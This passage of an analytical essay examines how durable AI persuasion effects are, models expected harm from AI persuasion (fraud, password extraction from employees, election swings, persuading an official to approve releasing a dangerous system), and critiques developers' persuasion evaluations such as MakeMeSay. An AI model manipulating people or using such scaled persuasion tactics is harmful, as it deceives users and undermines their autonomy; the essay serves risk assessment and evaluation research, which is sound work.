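Corrections of false beliefs seem to last longer. In the best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than two thousand people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 over three rounds of messages. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction showed little sign of fading two months later.

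Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, used the same method on myths about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. They asked 375 people to rate 16 myths and picked the one each person believed most strongly. Participants then discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage about it, or had a neutral chat. The table gives average belief on a scale from 0 to 100 among those who answered every survey.

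| | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

A follow-up without a control group can make persuasion look much more durable than it is. In the first row, the AI group's belief in the myth fell by 39 points and was still down by 34 two months later, which is 88% of the original drop. But belief also fell by 14 points in the neutral group, where nobody had argued against the myth. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, and some participants may have looked up the answer. Compared with the neutral group, the AI's effect fell from 33 points to 18, so 55% of it remained.

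Corbett and Tangen conclude that the AI's advantage over the textbook passage had diminished by two months, but their figures only weakly support this. Adjusted for people's initial belief, the gap was 9.8 points just after the session, 12.2 at ten days and 8.1 at two months. The last gap is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10), but the study is too small to distinguish a gap of 8 points from one of 10.

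It is unclear why these corrections outlast changes in political opinion. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI changed conspiracy beliefs much less when researchers told it to argue without evidence, so evidence is part of why the corrections work. But facts and evidence also worked best for changing political opinions, and those changes faded. How long a change lasts may depend more on what people hear afterwards. Voters keep hearing both sides of arguments about tax, but few people come across new evidence for the myth that we use only 10% of our brains.

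### Short follow-ups that found no loss

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had an AI question people about the limits of their own knowledge. Participants' willingness to accept that they might be wrong rose by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale compared with a control group, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. But the margin of error on the difference between the two measurements is about 0.09 points, so nearly half of the effect could have faded undetected.

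In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the gap between the persuasive and control chatbots on an index of moral persuasion appeared to grow from an initial 0.107 to 0.128 after two weeks. But the later comparison included only 45 people, so the true gap at two weeks could have been close to zero or twice as large.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but that an AI trying to strengthen those views failed to do so. People can become less sure of an opinion without changing it, so a survey that records only which side they are on would miss this effect.

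The next table lists the follow-up results on attitudes. Effects are relative to a control group, except in the conspiracy study, where the figure is the average fall in belief. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Study and subject | Interval | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retained share | Who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjabin and Baten: intellectual humility | 14 days | 0.19 of a point | 0.19 of a point | About 100% | About 346 of 400 |
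| *Brief chatbot interactions*: moral judgements | 2 weeks | 0.107 | 0.128 | 120% | 45 analysed, of 53 |
| *AI Weakens*: confidence in political views | Up to 21 days | Lower confidence | Still lower | – | – |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues: UK political issues | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36–42% | – |
| Lin and colleagues: US presidential candidates | 1 month | 1.5–3.9 points | About 0.5–1.3 points | About a third | – |
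| Corbett and Tangen: psychology myths | 2 months | 33 points | 18 points | 55% | 326 of 375 |
| Costello and colleagues: conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 20% | About 20% | Near 100% | – |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues: UK policies, AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% | 2,782 of 4,055 (AI, human and control groups) |
| The same study, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% | As above |

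### How fast does the effect fade?

The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same proportion of its size every day. It then decays exponentially and has a half-life, h, which we can calculate from the share left after t days:

h = t × ln 2 / ln(1 / share left)

If 39% of the effect remains after 30 days, the middle of the one-month range, the half-life is 30 × 0.693 / 0.942, or about 22 days. Ten months is nearly 14 half-lives, so less than 0.01% of the effect should remain, and 12.9 points should have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured 1.9 points, and even the bottom of their interval, 0.4, is hundreds of times larger than this prediction. Some participants answered after five months rather than ten, but they too should have kept less than 1% of the effect.

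A half-life calculated from the later result doesn't match the earlier one. If 14% of the effect is left after ten months, the half-life is about 107 days, and 82% should remain after the first month. That is twice the share Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found.

Both results are consistent with an effect that is partly permanent and partly temporary. If 14% of the effect is permanent, the other 86% would need a half-life of about 17 days to leave 39% of the original effect after 30 days.

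| Share of the effect left after | One half-life of 22 days | Fast loss plus a lasting 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 39% |
| 2 months | 15% | 21% |
| 3 months | 6% | 16% |
| 10 months | Almost nothing | 14% |

On this account, most of the attitude change that researchers measure on the day comes from arguments that are fresh in people's minds but soon forgotten, and a small part comes from people who reach a new conclusion and keep it. As with an immediate effect, the average doesn't show how many such people there are. If a seventh of the average change remains, everyone may have kept a seventh of their change, or one person in seven may have kept all of it.

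The remaining effect may not be permanent either. If it kept shrinking, but ever more slowly, 39% of the original effect could be left after one month and 21% after ten months. The latter would be 2.7 points, which is within the researchers' interval. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the effect levels off or keeps shrinking.

The two measurements also come from experiments with different models, issues and conversation lengths, any of which could affect how much of a change lasts. If participants in the debating experiments had retained 60% of the change after one month, for example, the early loss would have been much slower than the table suggests.

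Researchers could find out how long the effects last by randomly assigning participants in one study to a single follow-up survey after a week, a month, three months or a year, and then comparing the groups. This would be better than surveying everyone repeatedly, because each survey reminds people of the conversation and of their earlier answer.

### How does this compare with human persuasion?

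The effects of political advertising fade faster. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), by Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, describes an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas that randomly varied where and when Rick Perry's campaign ran television advertisements and surveyed voters throughout. The advertisements strongly affected support for Perry, but the effect had largely disappeared within a week or two. By that standard, the effect of an AI conversation is unusually durable if more than a third of it remains after a month. Rand told AFP that evidence of any effect a month later is "comparatively rare" in social science.

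The effects of some human conversations last much longer. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied canvassers who went door to door in Miami and talked to voters for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to the experience of transgender people. The resulting fall in prejudice lasted at least three months.

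The same researchers later tested which part of the conversation mattered, in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020). Arguments alone had no effect on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that also included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories had a small effect, about 0.08 standard deviations, which lasted at least four months. If policy ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 1.9-point effect of AI persuasion that remained after ten months is also about 0.08 standard deviations.

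The human persuaders in the debating experiments, by contrast, had no detectable effect months later. They were strangers typing to survey participants about policy, which differs in both subject and setting from a doorstep conversation about prejudice. Those differences may explain the contrast in results more than the persuaders' skill does.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told some of their models to imitate this style of canvassing, and those models changed attitudes less than models told simply to be persuasive. The models told to use facts changed attitudes most. But this ranking is based on immediate effects, and the strategy with the largest immediate effect may not have the largest effect after six months. If the effects of personal stories fade more slowly than those of facts, a developer who selects test prompts by their immediate effect would underestimate how much lasting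 change the model can produce.

### Who comes back?

Some participants never answer the follow-up survey. If they differ from those who do, the survey can show a lasting effect where none exists or hide a real one.

Suppose a chatbot has no lasting effect, and average support for a policy is 50 among both the 100 people who talked to it and the 100 in the control group. Everyone in the control group returns for the follow-up survey. In the chatbot group, 20 people who dislike the policy (average rating 20) don't return because the conversation irritated them. The 80 who return have an average rating of 57.5, so the chatbot appears to have a lasting effect of 7.5 points.

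Equal drop-out in both groups distorts the results less than unequal drop-out, but it still leaves an unrepresentative sample. About 69% of participants in the debating experiments returned, and they may be more interested in politics, or more loyal to the survey company, than those who didn't.

Researchers can check for unequal drop-out and its effects in several ways. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. They also reweighted the answers to account for the kinds of people who were missing, and calculated how far drop-out could have distorted the comparison in the worst case. The AI still had a lead after the reweighting and in the worst case.

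Dropout was less even in Corbett and Tangen's study. By two months, 20% of the neutral group had left, compared with 11% of the AI group and 8% of the textbook group. Those who left had begun with similar beliefs to those who stayed, but the conversation may still have affected them differently. A worst-case check would remove 11 of the 111 people who returned from the AI group, to match the 100 in the neutral group. Removing either the 11 with the strongest belief in the myth or the 11 with the weakest would shift the AI group's average by roughly 6 points, in opposite directions. An effect of 18 points would remain in either case, but the 8-point gap between the AI and the textbook might not.

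### What happens when people talk to an AI again and again?

All these follow-ups measure how much of the effect of one or a few conversations remains. But people who use chatbots may talk to them every day, so an AI could renew an effect that fades.

Rapid decay would give little protection against a persuader who can keep coming back. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 12.9 points and 39% of that shift remains a month later. If each monthly conversation only restores the original effect, the opinion stays between about 5 and 13 points from where it started. If each one instead adds another 12.9 points to what remains, the opinion eventually ranges between about 8 and 21 points away. Nobody seems to have tested whether a tenth open conversation works as well as the first, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations among the main questions for future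 research.

The closest large experiment tested hidden persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
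- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. With about a thousand people in each group, the smaller effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

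Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result is good evidence against the common fear that a company could substantially shift its users' politics by slipping arguments into everyday chats, but weaker evidence that repetition doesn't work. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets may hardly ever mention economic policy, so eight weeks of use could contain very little persuasion.

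*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates receiving a message from accepting it, two steps that help to explain the result. Covert argument may have failed because users received so little of it, because the chatbot had to be subtle, or because any early persuasion had faded by the end. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. Even if two-thirds of that effect faded in a month, as in the American election study, about 7 of the 21 points would remain.

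A test of repeated persuasion would need a group whose members each had an open conversation with an AI every week. Political campaigns may struggle to get voters to agree to weekly conversations, but victims of romance fraud already talk to the fraudster daily.

Repeated use of an AI can also change people in ways that a single session doesn't reveal. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with an AI made their judgements 21% more accurate on average. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy on new items without the AI was 15.3% lower than at the start. This drop is relative to the participants' own earlier performance, not a control group, so boredom may explain some of it. If the effect is real, people can become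 more dependent on an AI's judgement even when the AI corrects their beliefs.

### A lasting attitude and a repeated act

The debating researchers also followed up the people whom Claude or professional canvassers had asked to give to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, these participants received a new £1 bonus and could again donate any part of it, but without a conversation first. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The gap between the two fell from 14.7 percentage points of the bonus on the day of the conversation to 1.4 (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of it remained.

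The follow-up asked people to make a second decision about money, so it doesn't show that Claude's influence on attitudes towards the charity had disappeared. Someone could think just as well of Save the Children as before but feel they had already done their share. To find out whether attitudes lasted, the researchers would have to ask about them separately.

A change in behaviour can also persist when people face a new decision. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which patients had access to a chatbot that stopped working when their medical visit ended. Three to six months after the experiment, those who had used the chatbot sought care as often as others, but its effect on medical testing was still present at their later visits. The doctors hadn't changed how they treated other patients, so the patients themselves probably carried the effect from one visit to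 the next.

The researchers offer two explanations. One conversation may have permanently changed what patients wanted and asked for, or patients may have kept consulting other AI tools on their own. In the second case, the original effect could have faded within weeks, as the effects on political opinions did, while new conversations kept the behaviour going.

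## Which outcome fits which kind of harm?

A persuasive effect has to last only until the harm is done. A fraudster needs the victim's trust until the bank transfer goes through, whereas someone recruiting a helper for a long project must keep that person willing for months. Harms also differ in what people must do and how many people must do it. These differences are the main argument against defining every danger threshold by the same outcome.

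### What each harm requires

| Harm | Act required | Time window | Whose response matters | Closest measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | One payment | Minutes after the request | The few who comply | Costly action |
| Disclosed secret | One disclosure | Minutes after the request | Possibly a single employee | Costly action |
| Swung election | A vote, or staying at home | Polling day | The average, where the race is close | Vote choice and turnout on the day |
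| Bad decision approved | One approval | Until the decision takes effect | One official or a small panel | The decision itself |
| Recruited helper | Repeated costly acts | Months | The few who agree and continue | Repeated costly action |
| Shifted public opinion | None in particular | Years | The average across a population | Durable attitude change |

Fraud and disclosed secrets look alike in the table, but their harm grows differently. Fraud losses rise with each new victim, while the first employee who gives away a password may do nearly all the damage.

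In an election, getting a voter to switch to the opposing candidate changes the margin twice as much as mobilising a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If a candidate is ahead by 10,000 votes, an AI system could overturn that lead by getting 5,001 of the candidate's voters to switch to the runner-up, or by mobilising 10,001 of the runner-up's supporters. An evaluator would therefore have to measure both effects and know how close the race is.

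A good test of whether an AI system could get one official to approve something dangerous would be to give officials cases with known answers and count how often the AI gets them to approve one they should reject. The public's average response is weak evidence of this. The AI's chance of success also depends on how the organisation makes decisions. Suppose three reviewers must all agree, and the AI has a 20% chance of persuading each one. Its chance of persuading all three is 0.8% if their judgements are independent, but close to 20% if an argument that fools one of them fools them all.

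A single conversation can show whether someone agrees to help, but not whether they continue. If one person in 100 agrees and 90% of helpers continue each month, only about one person in 190 is still helping after six months. An AI system could improve those odds by building a relationship with people. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that the AI doesn't need to persuade anyone permanently in one go, as long as people trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wears off. One of its definitions of "moderately competent persuasion" is an AI companion that half of people have bonded with after some months, and that influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. A test for that kind of influence would have to record whether people return.

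### A simple model of expected harm

For harms that add up from person to person, such as fraud, a simple model is:

expected harm = people reached × share who engage × added probability of the harmful act within the time window × harm per act

"Added" means compared with what would otherwise have happened, which may include persuasion by someone else. In the donation experiment described earlier, the AI raised giving by 21.3p per person compared with a neutral chat, but by 14.7p compared with a professional canvasser. A charity that replaced its canvassers with the AI would therefore gain 14.7p per person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say researchers need to find out what AI persuasion displaces before they can estimate its net effect on society.

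Most experiments measure only the added probability, because the researchers pay people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* also measures the share of people who engage. Its researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement seen by a million people would lead to about 8,800 conversations. The next table combines this figure with three published effects.

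| Outcome | Effect per conversation | Result per million people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Support for an immigration policy about five weeks later | +5 pp | About 440 extra supporters |
| Signing a petition | +19.7 pp | About 1,740 extra signatures |
| Donating from a £1 bonus | +21.3p | About £1,880 |

These results are rough upper bounds for one conversation with the models tested. The effects come from paid participants, and the study that used advertisements found that survey participants engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta did. The advertisements also came from a university, which may have attracted more people than a campaign would. A better model, or one that people already use every day, could have larger effects.

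The last factor, harm per act, can't be estimated independently of the others. The added probability would be far lower for a £10,000 payment to a fraudster than for a signature, though nobody has measured how much lower. Multiplying £10,000 by the 1,740 signatures, which gives £17.4 million, would therefore overstate the loss.

The model also needs adjusting when harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people persuaded. In an election, 5,000 switched votes might not change the winner, but one more might. For password theft, the important quantity is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

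### Why reach can matter more than persuasiveness

The same researchers estimated what a campaign would pay for each person it persuades. A conversation cost $2.39 to $3.68, depending on how they recruited people, so with an effect of 5 percentage points, each persuaded person would cost $48 to $74, compared with an estimated $100 for video advertisements. They call the results "votes", but they measured agreement with a policy rather than voting.

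The chatbot's cost advantage depends heavily on the assumption that it would keep its full effect in real life, while advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate the figure for advertisements, and used the lowest answer. The researchers had some reason for caution, since field studies often find that campaigning has very small effects. With the median answer of 14%, however, advertisements would cost only about $7 per persuaded person. Advertisements are cheaper than the chatbot if they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect.

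Reaching enough people was a bigger obstacle than price. The researchers estimated that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Recruiting every American user of the survey platform Prolific would persuade about 5,500 more.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on the same immigration policy in August 2025. The models raised support by 20 percentage points immediately after the conversation, compared with about 13 for the earlier chatbots and 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the 57,000 would become about 89,000. Getting 9% of people to talk to the chatbot instead of 0.9% would increase the original 57,000 to 570,000.

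Tappin (2025) makes this argument more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Differences between AI models fit that pattern. In a further experiment on the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues found that the most persuasive of four companies' models changed people's support by 16.7 percentage points and the least persuasive by 10.7, a ratio of about 1.6. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that for action, too, the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. So whichever outcome a developer measures, it can't infer the risk to public opinion from the effect of one conversation.

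It is unclear how much engagement political chatbots could attract. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the US and the UK to judge descriptions of campaign conversations. People rated AI outreach as less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than human outreach, and they thought less of the organisation behind it. Willingness to take part was the only measure on which AI did not consistently do worse. In the descriptions, the campaign disclosed that it was using AI, so these reactions may not apply to a covert operation.

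Researchers also disagree about whether greater exposure would change public opinion much. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting change at scale will remain difficult. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) gives a reason not to dismiss small experimental effects. A single advertisement is a tiny share of the political communication someone encounters in a lifetime, so each exposure could have a very small effect even if all the exposures together largely determined their views.

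The two positions are compatible if most political messages cancel out. Rival campaigns push voters in opposite directions, which keeps the total effect small. A widely used chatbot that consistently favoured one side would face no rival within its own conversations, so its small effects could add up.

### When one success is enough

For a spy trying to obtain a password, the average employee's response hardly matters. If each person complies with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people complies is

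P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People approached | If 1 in 1,000 would comply | If 1 in 10,000 would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

An AI system that persuades only one employee in 1,000 is a poor persuader by any ordinary standard, but a spy who could approach all 1,000 would probably succeed, because one is enough. Human spies rarely have time for a thousand conversations. An AI system can hold them simultaneously, and each conversation in the Meta campaigns cost only about 5 cents in computing.

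We can't infer this rate from an average attitude shift. Suppose that, at a company of 1,000, one chatbot raises every employee's trust in it by 10 points, but nobody gives it a password. Another raises only one employee's trust, by 60 points, and that employee gives it the password. The second chatbot's average effect is 0.06 points, which is too small for even the largest experiments to detect. A 5-point threshold for the average shift would block the first chatbot and allow the second, even though only the second obtained a password.

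Behavioural tests can also miss rare compliance unless they are large. If none of n participants complies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The donation experiment had 1,528 people in its AI group. If nobody in a group that size complied, researchers still could not rule out a rate of one in 510. Ruling out one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people, and they would have to resemble the employees a spy would choose.

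The 63% figure applies only if people respond independently of one another. In a real company, the first suspicious employee might warn everyone else, which would reduce the chance of success. People may also respond alike because they had the same training. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the spy's cover story is good enough to fool one employee in 100, and a 90% chance that it fools nobody. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one success among 1,000 people is only about 10%. But a spy who can identify the most trusting employees could succeed after far fewer attempts.

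Fraud can also be profitable at a low success rate. At $3.68 per conversation, the highest of the recruitment costs above, a fraudster who took $10,000 from each victim would break even with one victim in about 2,700 conversations. A real fraud may need weeks of messages, but most of the $3.68 went to advertising, which the fraudster would pay for only once per person.

Tappin's argument about exposure is weaker for harms like these, because persuasiveness could vary as much as reach does when the act is rare. An AI system that already moves opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale cannot become a hundred times more persuasive, but the share of people who comply with a fraudster could rise a hundredfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

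### Early warning, action or lasting influence?

People who favour an attitude threshold can accept that most harm requires action and still treat attitude change as an early warning. Their argument is strongest where harm depends on many people changing their minds, as with shifts in public opinion or attempts to win over opposing voters in an election. A developer could test each new model cheaply and investigate further if it changed attitudes more than earlier models did.

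But a warning system must not miss too many dangers, and attitude tests would miss both rare cases of compliance and the kind of mobilisation seen in the petition experiments. A high attitude score could reasonably trigger further tests, but those tests would still be needed after a low score.

The warning would be even weaker if developers asked people only how persuasive a message seemed. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* criticises OpenAI for basing its "medium" rating of the model o1 mainly on such judgements, which rarely correlate with how much a message changes people's minds.

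The argument for using action as the defining outcome is that harm usually occurs when someone acts. Five of the six harms in the first table require an identifiable act, so a behavioural threshold would cover more of them than an attitude threshold.

Harm through shifted public opinion is the exception, because a government may drop a vaccination programme when polls turn against it, before any voter has done anything. An experiment on ordinary citizens would not measure the government's decision, even though that decision could be counted as the harmful act. The relevant outcome would be the citizens' attitudes, which would have to last long enough for the government to respond.

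"Action" also covers very different behaviours. A test that counts donations from a £1 bonus is weak evidence of how many employees would disclose a password or how many recruits would still be helping after six months. The expected-harm model can express each case as the added probability of a harmful act within a time window, but a regulator must still name the act and the window for each harm.

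Those who treat lasting change as the test of real influence argue that many changes of opinion are superficial. *Risks from AI persuasion* distinguishes beliefs that strongly guide what people do from beliefs they profess for social reasons, such as to show loyalty to a group. Professed beliefs are probably easier to change and matter less. Asking people again months later would at least exclude changes that came from politeness or passing enthusiasm, but people can profess a belief for years without acting on it.

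Persuasion can lead to an irreversible act without changing someone's mind for long. If an AI persuades an official to approve the release of a dangerous system, the official's regret the next morning doesn't undo the release. A definition that required a lasting change of mind would class that AI as harmless, because its influence lasted less than a day.

Supporters of durability could answer that the harm must last, not the belief that caused it. That is a sensible way to judge a harm's severity, and OpenAI's 2025 criterion of "irremediable" harm is similar. But it removes the reason to survey participants again months later, except for harms such as recruitment and shifted public opinion, where the influence itself has to continue.

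### Does manipulation need an outcome to be harmful?

Many philosophers hold that manipulation wrongs a person whatever its results, whereas the argument so far has assumed that persuasion does harm only through its results. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. In one of their examples, a person who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner loses only an afternoon, and the house is clean. But someone else has secretly steered their decision, and people who discover this feel "played". Susser and colleagues consider this loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any loss of money.

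This is the process harm mentioned earlier, which El-Sayed and colleagues think all manipulation involves. Rational persuasion doesn't involve it, but can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, an AI system might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, who might then develop an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Noggle, who calls manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Susser and colleagues similarly accept that a greater benefit could justify manipulation. They think that a cafeteria may be manipulating its customers if it puts healthy food at eye level so that they choose it without noticing why, but that this alone doesn't make the practice unjustified.

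There are practical reasons to regulate the process rather than the outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are harmful. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one person but endanger another who is underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, while Akbulut and colleagues point out that a developer can reliably observe how a model behaves before releasing it.

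These are good reasons to restrict how a model treats people, but they don't show how dangerous it is. A chatbot that tries to make every user feel guilty and persuades none of them has wronged them all, even though nobody has lost money or changed their vote. An honest chatbot that persuades thousands of people to follow a strict diet might wrong nobody in this sense and still make many of them ill.

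Measuring manipulation could substitute for measuring danger if models that manipulated more also caused more harm. El-Sayed and colleagues expect some connection, because people whose reasoning has been undermined are more likely to choose badly. But the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted did not reliably predict changes in belief or behaviour.

Process harm also grows with exposure. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 8.8% of a chatbot's replies even when they had not told it to manipulate. At that rate, a million conversations of five replies each would contain about 440,000 manipulative replies. A regulator who considers each of them a wrong has grounds to limit how often a model manipulates people, even if few or none of them change their minds.

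## How does the choice of outcome change the verdict on the same AI system?

Suppose a regulator required safeguards for any AI system that is "more persuasive than expert humans". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured attitudes and donations on the day and months later, so we can apply this rule to four outcomes in their results. The leads in the table are in percentage points, with 95% intervals. For donations, one point is a penny of the £1 bonus.

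| Outcome | AI's lead | More persuasive than experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, same day | 4.6 over elite debaters (3.1 to 6.1); 5.9 over professional canvassers (4.3 to 7.5) | Yes |
| Donations, same day | 14.7 over professional canvassers (11.3 to 18.1) | Yes |
| Attitudes, 5–10 months later | 1.5 over all human persuaders (0.5 to 2.4) | Probably, but only slightly |
| Donations, about 4.5 months later | 1.4 over professional canvassers (−2.2 to 5.0) | Not shown |

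The result for attitudes months later is an imperfect test of the rule, because some of the human persuaders in that comparison weren't experts. Ordinary crowd workers, the least persuasive group, held about a fifth of the human conversations in the original studies. The AI's lead over the experts alone may therefore have been smaller than 1.5 points.

The rule also sets no minimum for how much more persuasive the AI must be. If the regulator required a lead of at least 3 points, the AI would exceed the threshold on both same-day outcomes. Its lead on attitudes months later would fall short, because the whole interval lies below 3. Later donations would remain undecided, since the true lead could be as high as 5. A 5-point rule could give either verdict depending on which policies the evaluator picked, because the AI's same-day lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across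 the ten policies.

A journalist could write an accurate but very different headline from each row. "AI beats champion debaters at changing minds" is fair if the article explains that these were typed conversations between strangers. "AI is more persuasive than any human" is not fair, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't test salespeople, negotiators, politicians, or the friends and doctors a listener already trusts. They also disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders compared with campaigners who can paste in prepared answers.

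The claim that "AI raises more for charity than professional fundraisers" is accurate for a £1 bonus, but it doesn't show that AI can talk people out of their savings. "Most of AI's effect on opinions is gone within a year" is also accurate, but it doesn't show that AI persuasion is harmless, because it leaves out what people did in the meantime, including giving the money. The claim that "AI has no lasting effect on giving" treats an uncertain result as evidence of no effect.

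### Developers' verdicts on the same models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues pooled results from six AI models. The developers of three of those models had also assessed them for persuasion or manipulation, using other outcomes.

| Model | What the developer measured | Developer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Opinions after people read its articles or talked to it | Medium for text, Low for voice |
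| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | Opinions, and willingness to donate or sign a petition | Not near the alert threshold |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI, 2026) | Whether another AI model said a codeword | No significant risk |

The lead over the debaters is a pooled result, so it doesn't prove that each of these three models would beat them alone, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o since rating it. The verdicts also don't contradict the experiments, since a system can out-argue a debater without being a severe danger. But someone who read only the developers' documents would have had little idea that a group of models including these three could out-argue the debaters.

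### What OpenAI's "medium" ratings measured

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text and voice separately in its August 2024 system card. In the text tests, people read articles by the model or talked to it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the effect of professional writers' articles. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, so OpenAI rated text just inside the Medium level.

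To test voice, OpenAI asked more than 3,800 people about their hypothetical party preferences after they heard an audio clip or had a spoken conversation. Conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans, and its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, so OpenAI kept voice at Low. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, the effects were close to zero (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips).

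That follow-up is a rare example of a developer measuring durability for a safety rating. It didn't change the verdict, because voice was already rated Low on the immediate results. But if the effects of text had faded as quickly, a rule that required a change to last a week would have put text at Low as well.

OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 a Medium rating for persuasion in December 2024, based on four tests. In two of them, people judged how persuasive the model's written arguments were. In the other two, o1 tried to talk another AI model into making a payment (MakeMePay) or saying a codeword (MakeMeSay). A payment is the right kind of outcome for fraud, but the money was imaginary and an AI model decided whether to pay. None of the four tests measured whether a person changed their mind or took any action.

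### A codeword game as a safety test

MakeMeSay is still used, even though OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. It is the only test of harmful manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). In the game, one model has 15 turns to get another model to say a particular word without saying it first, and loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, an older and smaller model. Its predecessor, Grok 4, had won 13%. xAI reasoned that the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation, so a model that does badly at it is unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion.

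That inference works only if the game and the danger require the same skill. xAI describes the danger as models that are superhuman at manipulating beliefs, which could lead to mass disinformation. In the experiments with debaters, the AI changed people's opinions largely by making many factual claims, which are of little use in MakeMeSay. Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 on most of xAI's tests of biology, chemistry and hacking. Its lower score on MakeMeSay could mean that it is less manipulative, but it could equally reflect something that has little to do with persuasion, such as how it follows the game's rules.

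In MakeMeSay, an observer can at least check whether the target said the codeword. Getting someone to say a word without realising that it matters somewhat resembles tricking an employee into revealing a secret. For that harm, MakeMeSay might be a more relevant test than an opinion survey, though an evaluator would still have to show that models that win against other models also succeed with people.

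### Google's verdicts on Gemini

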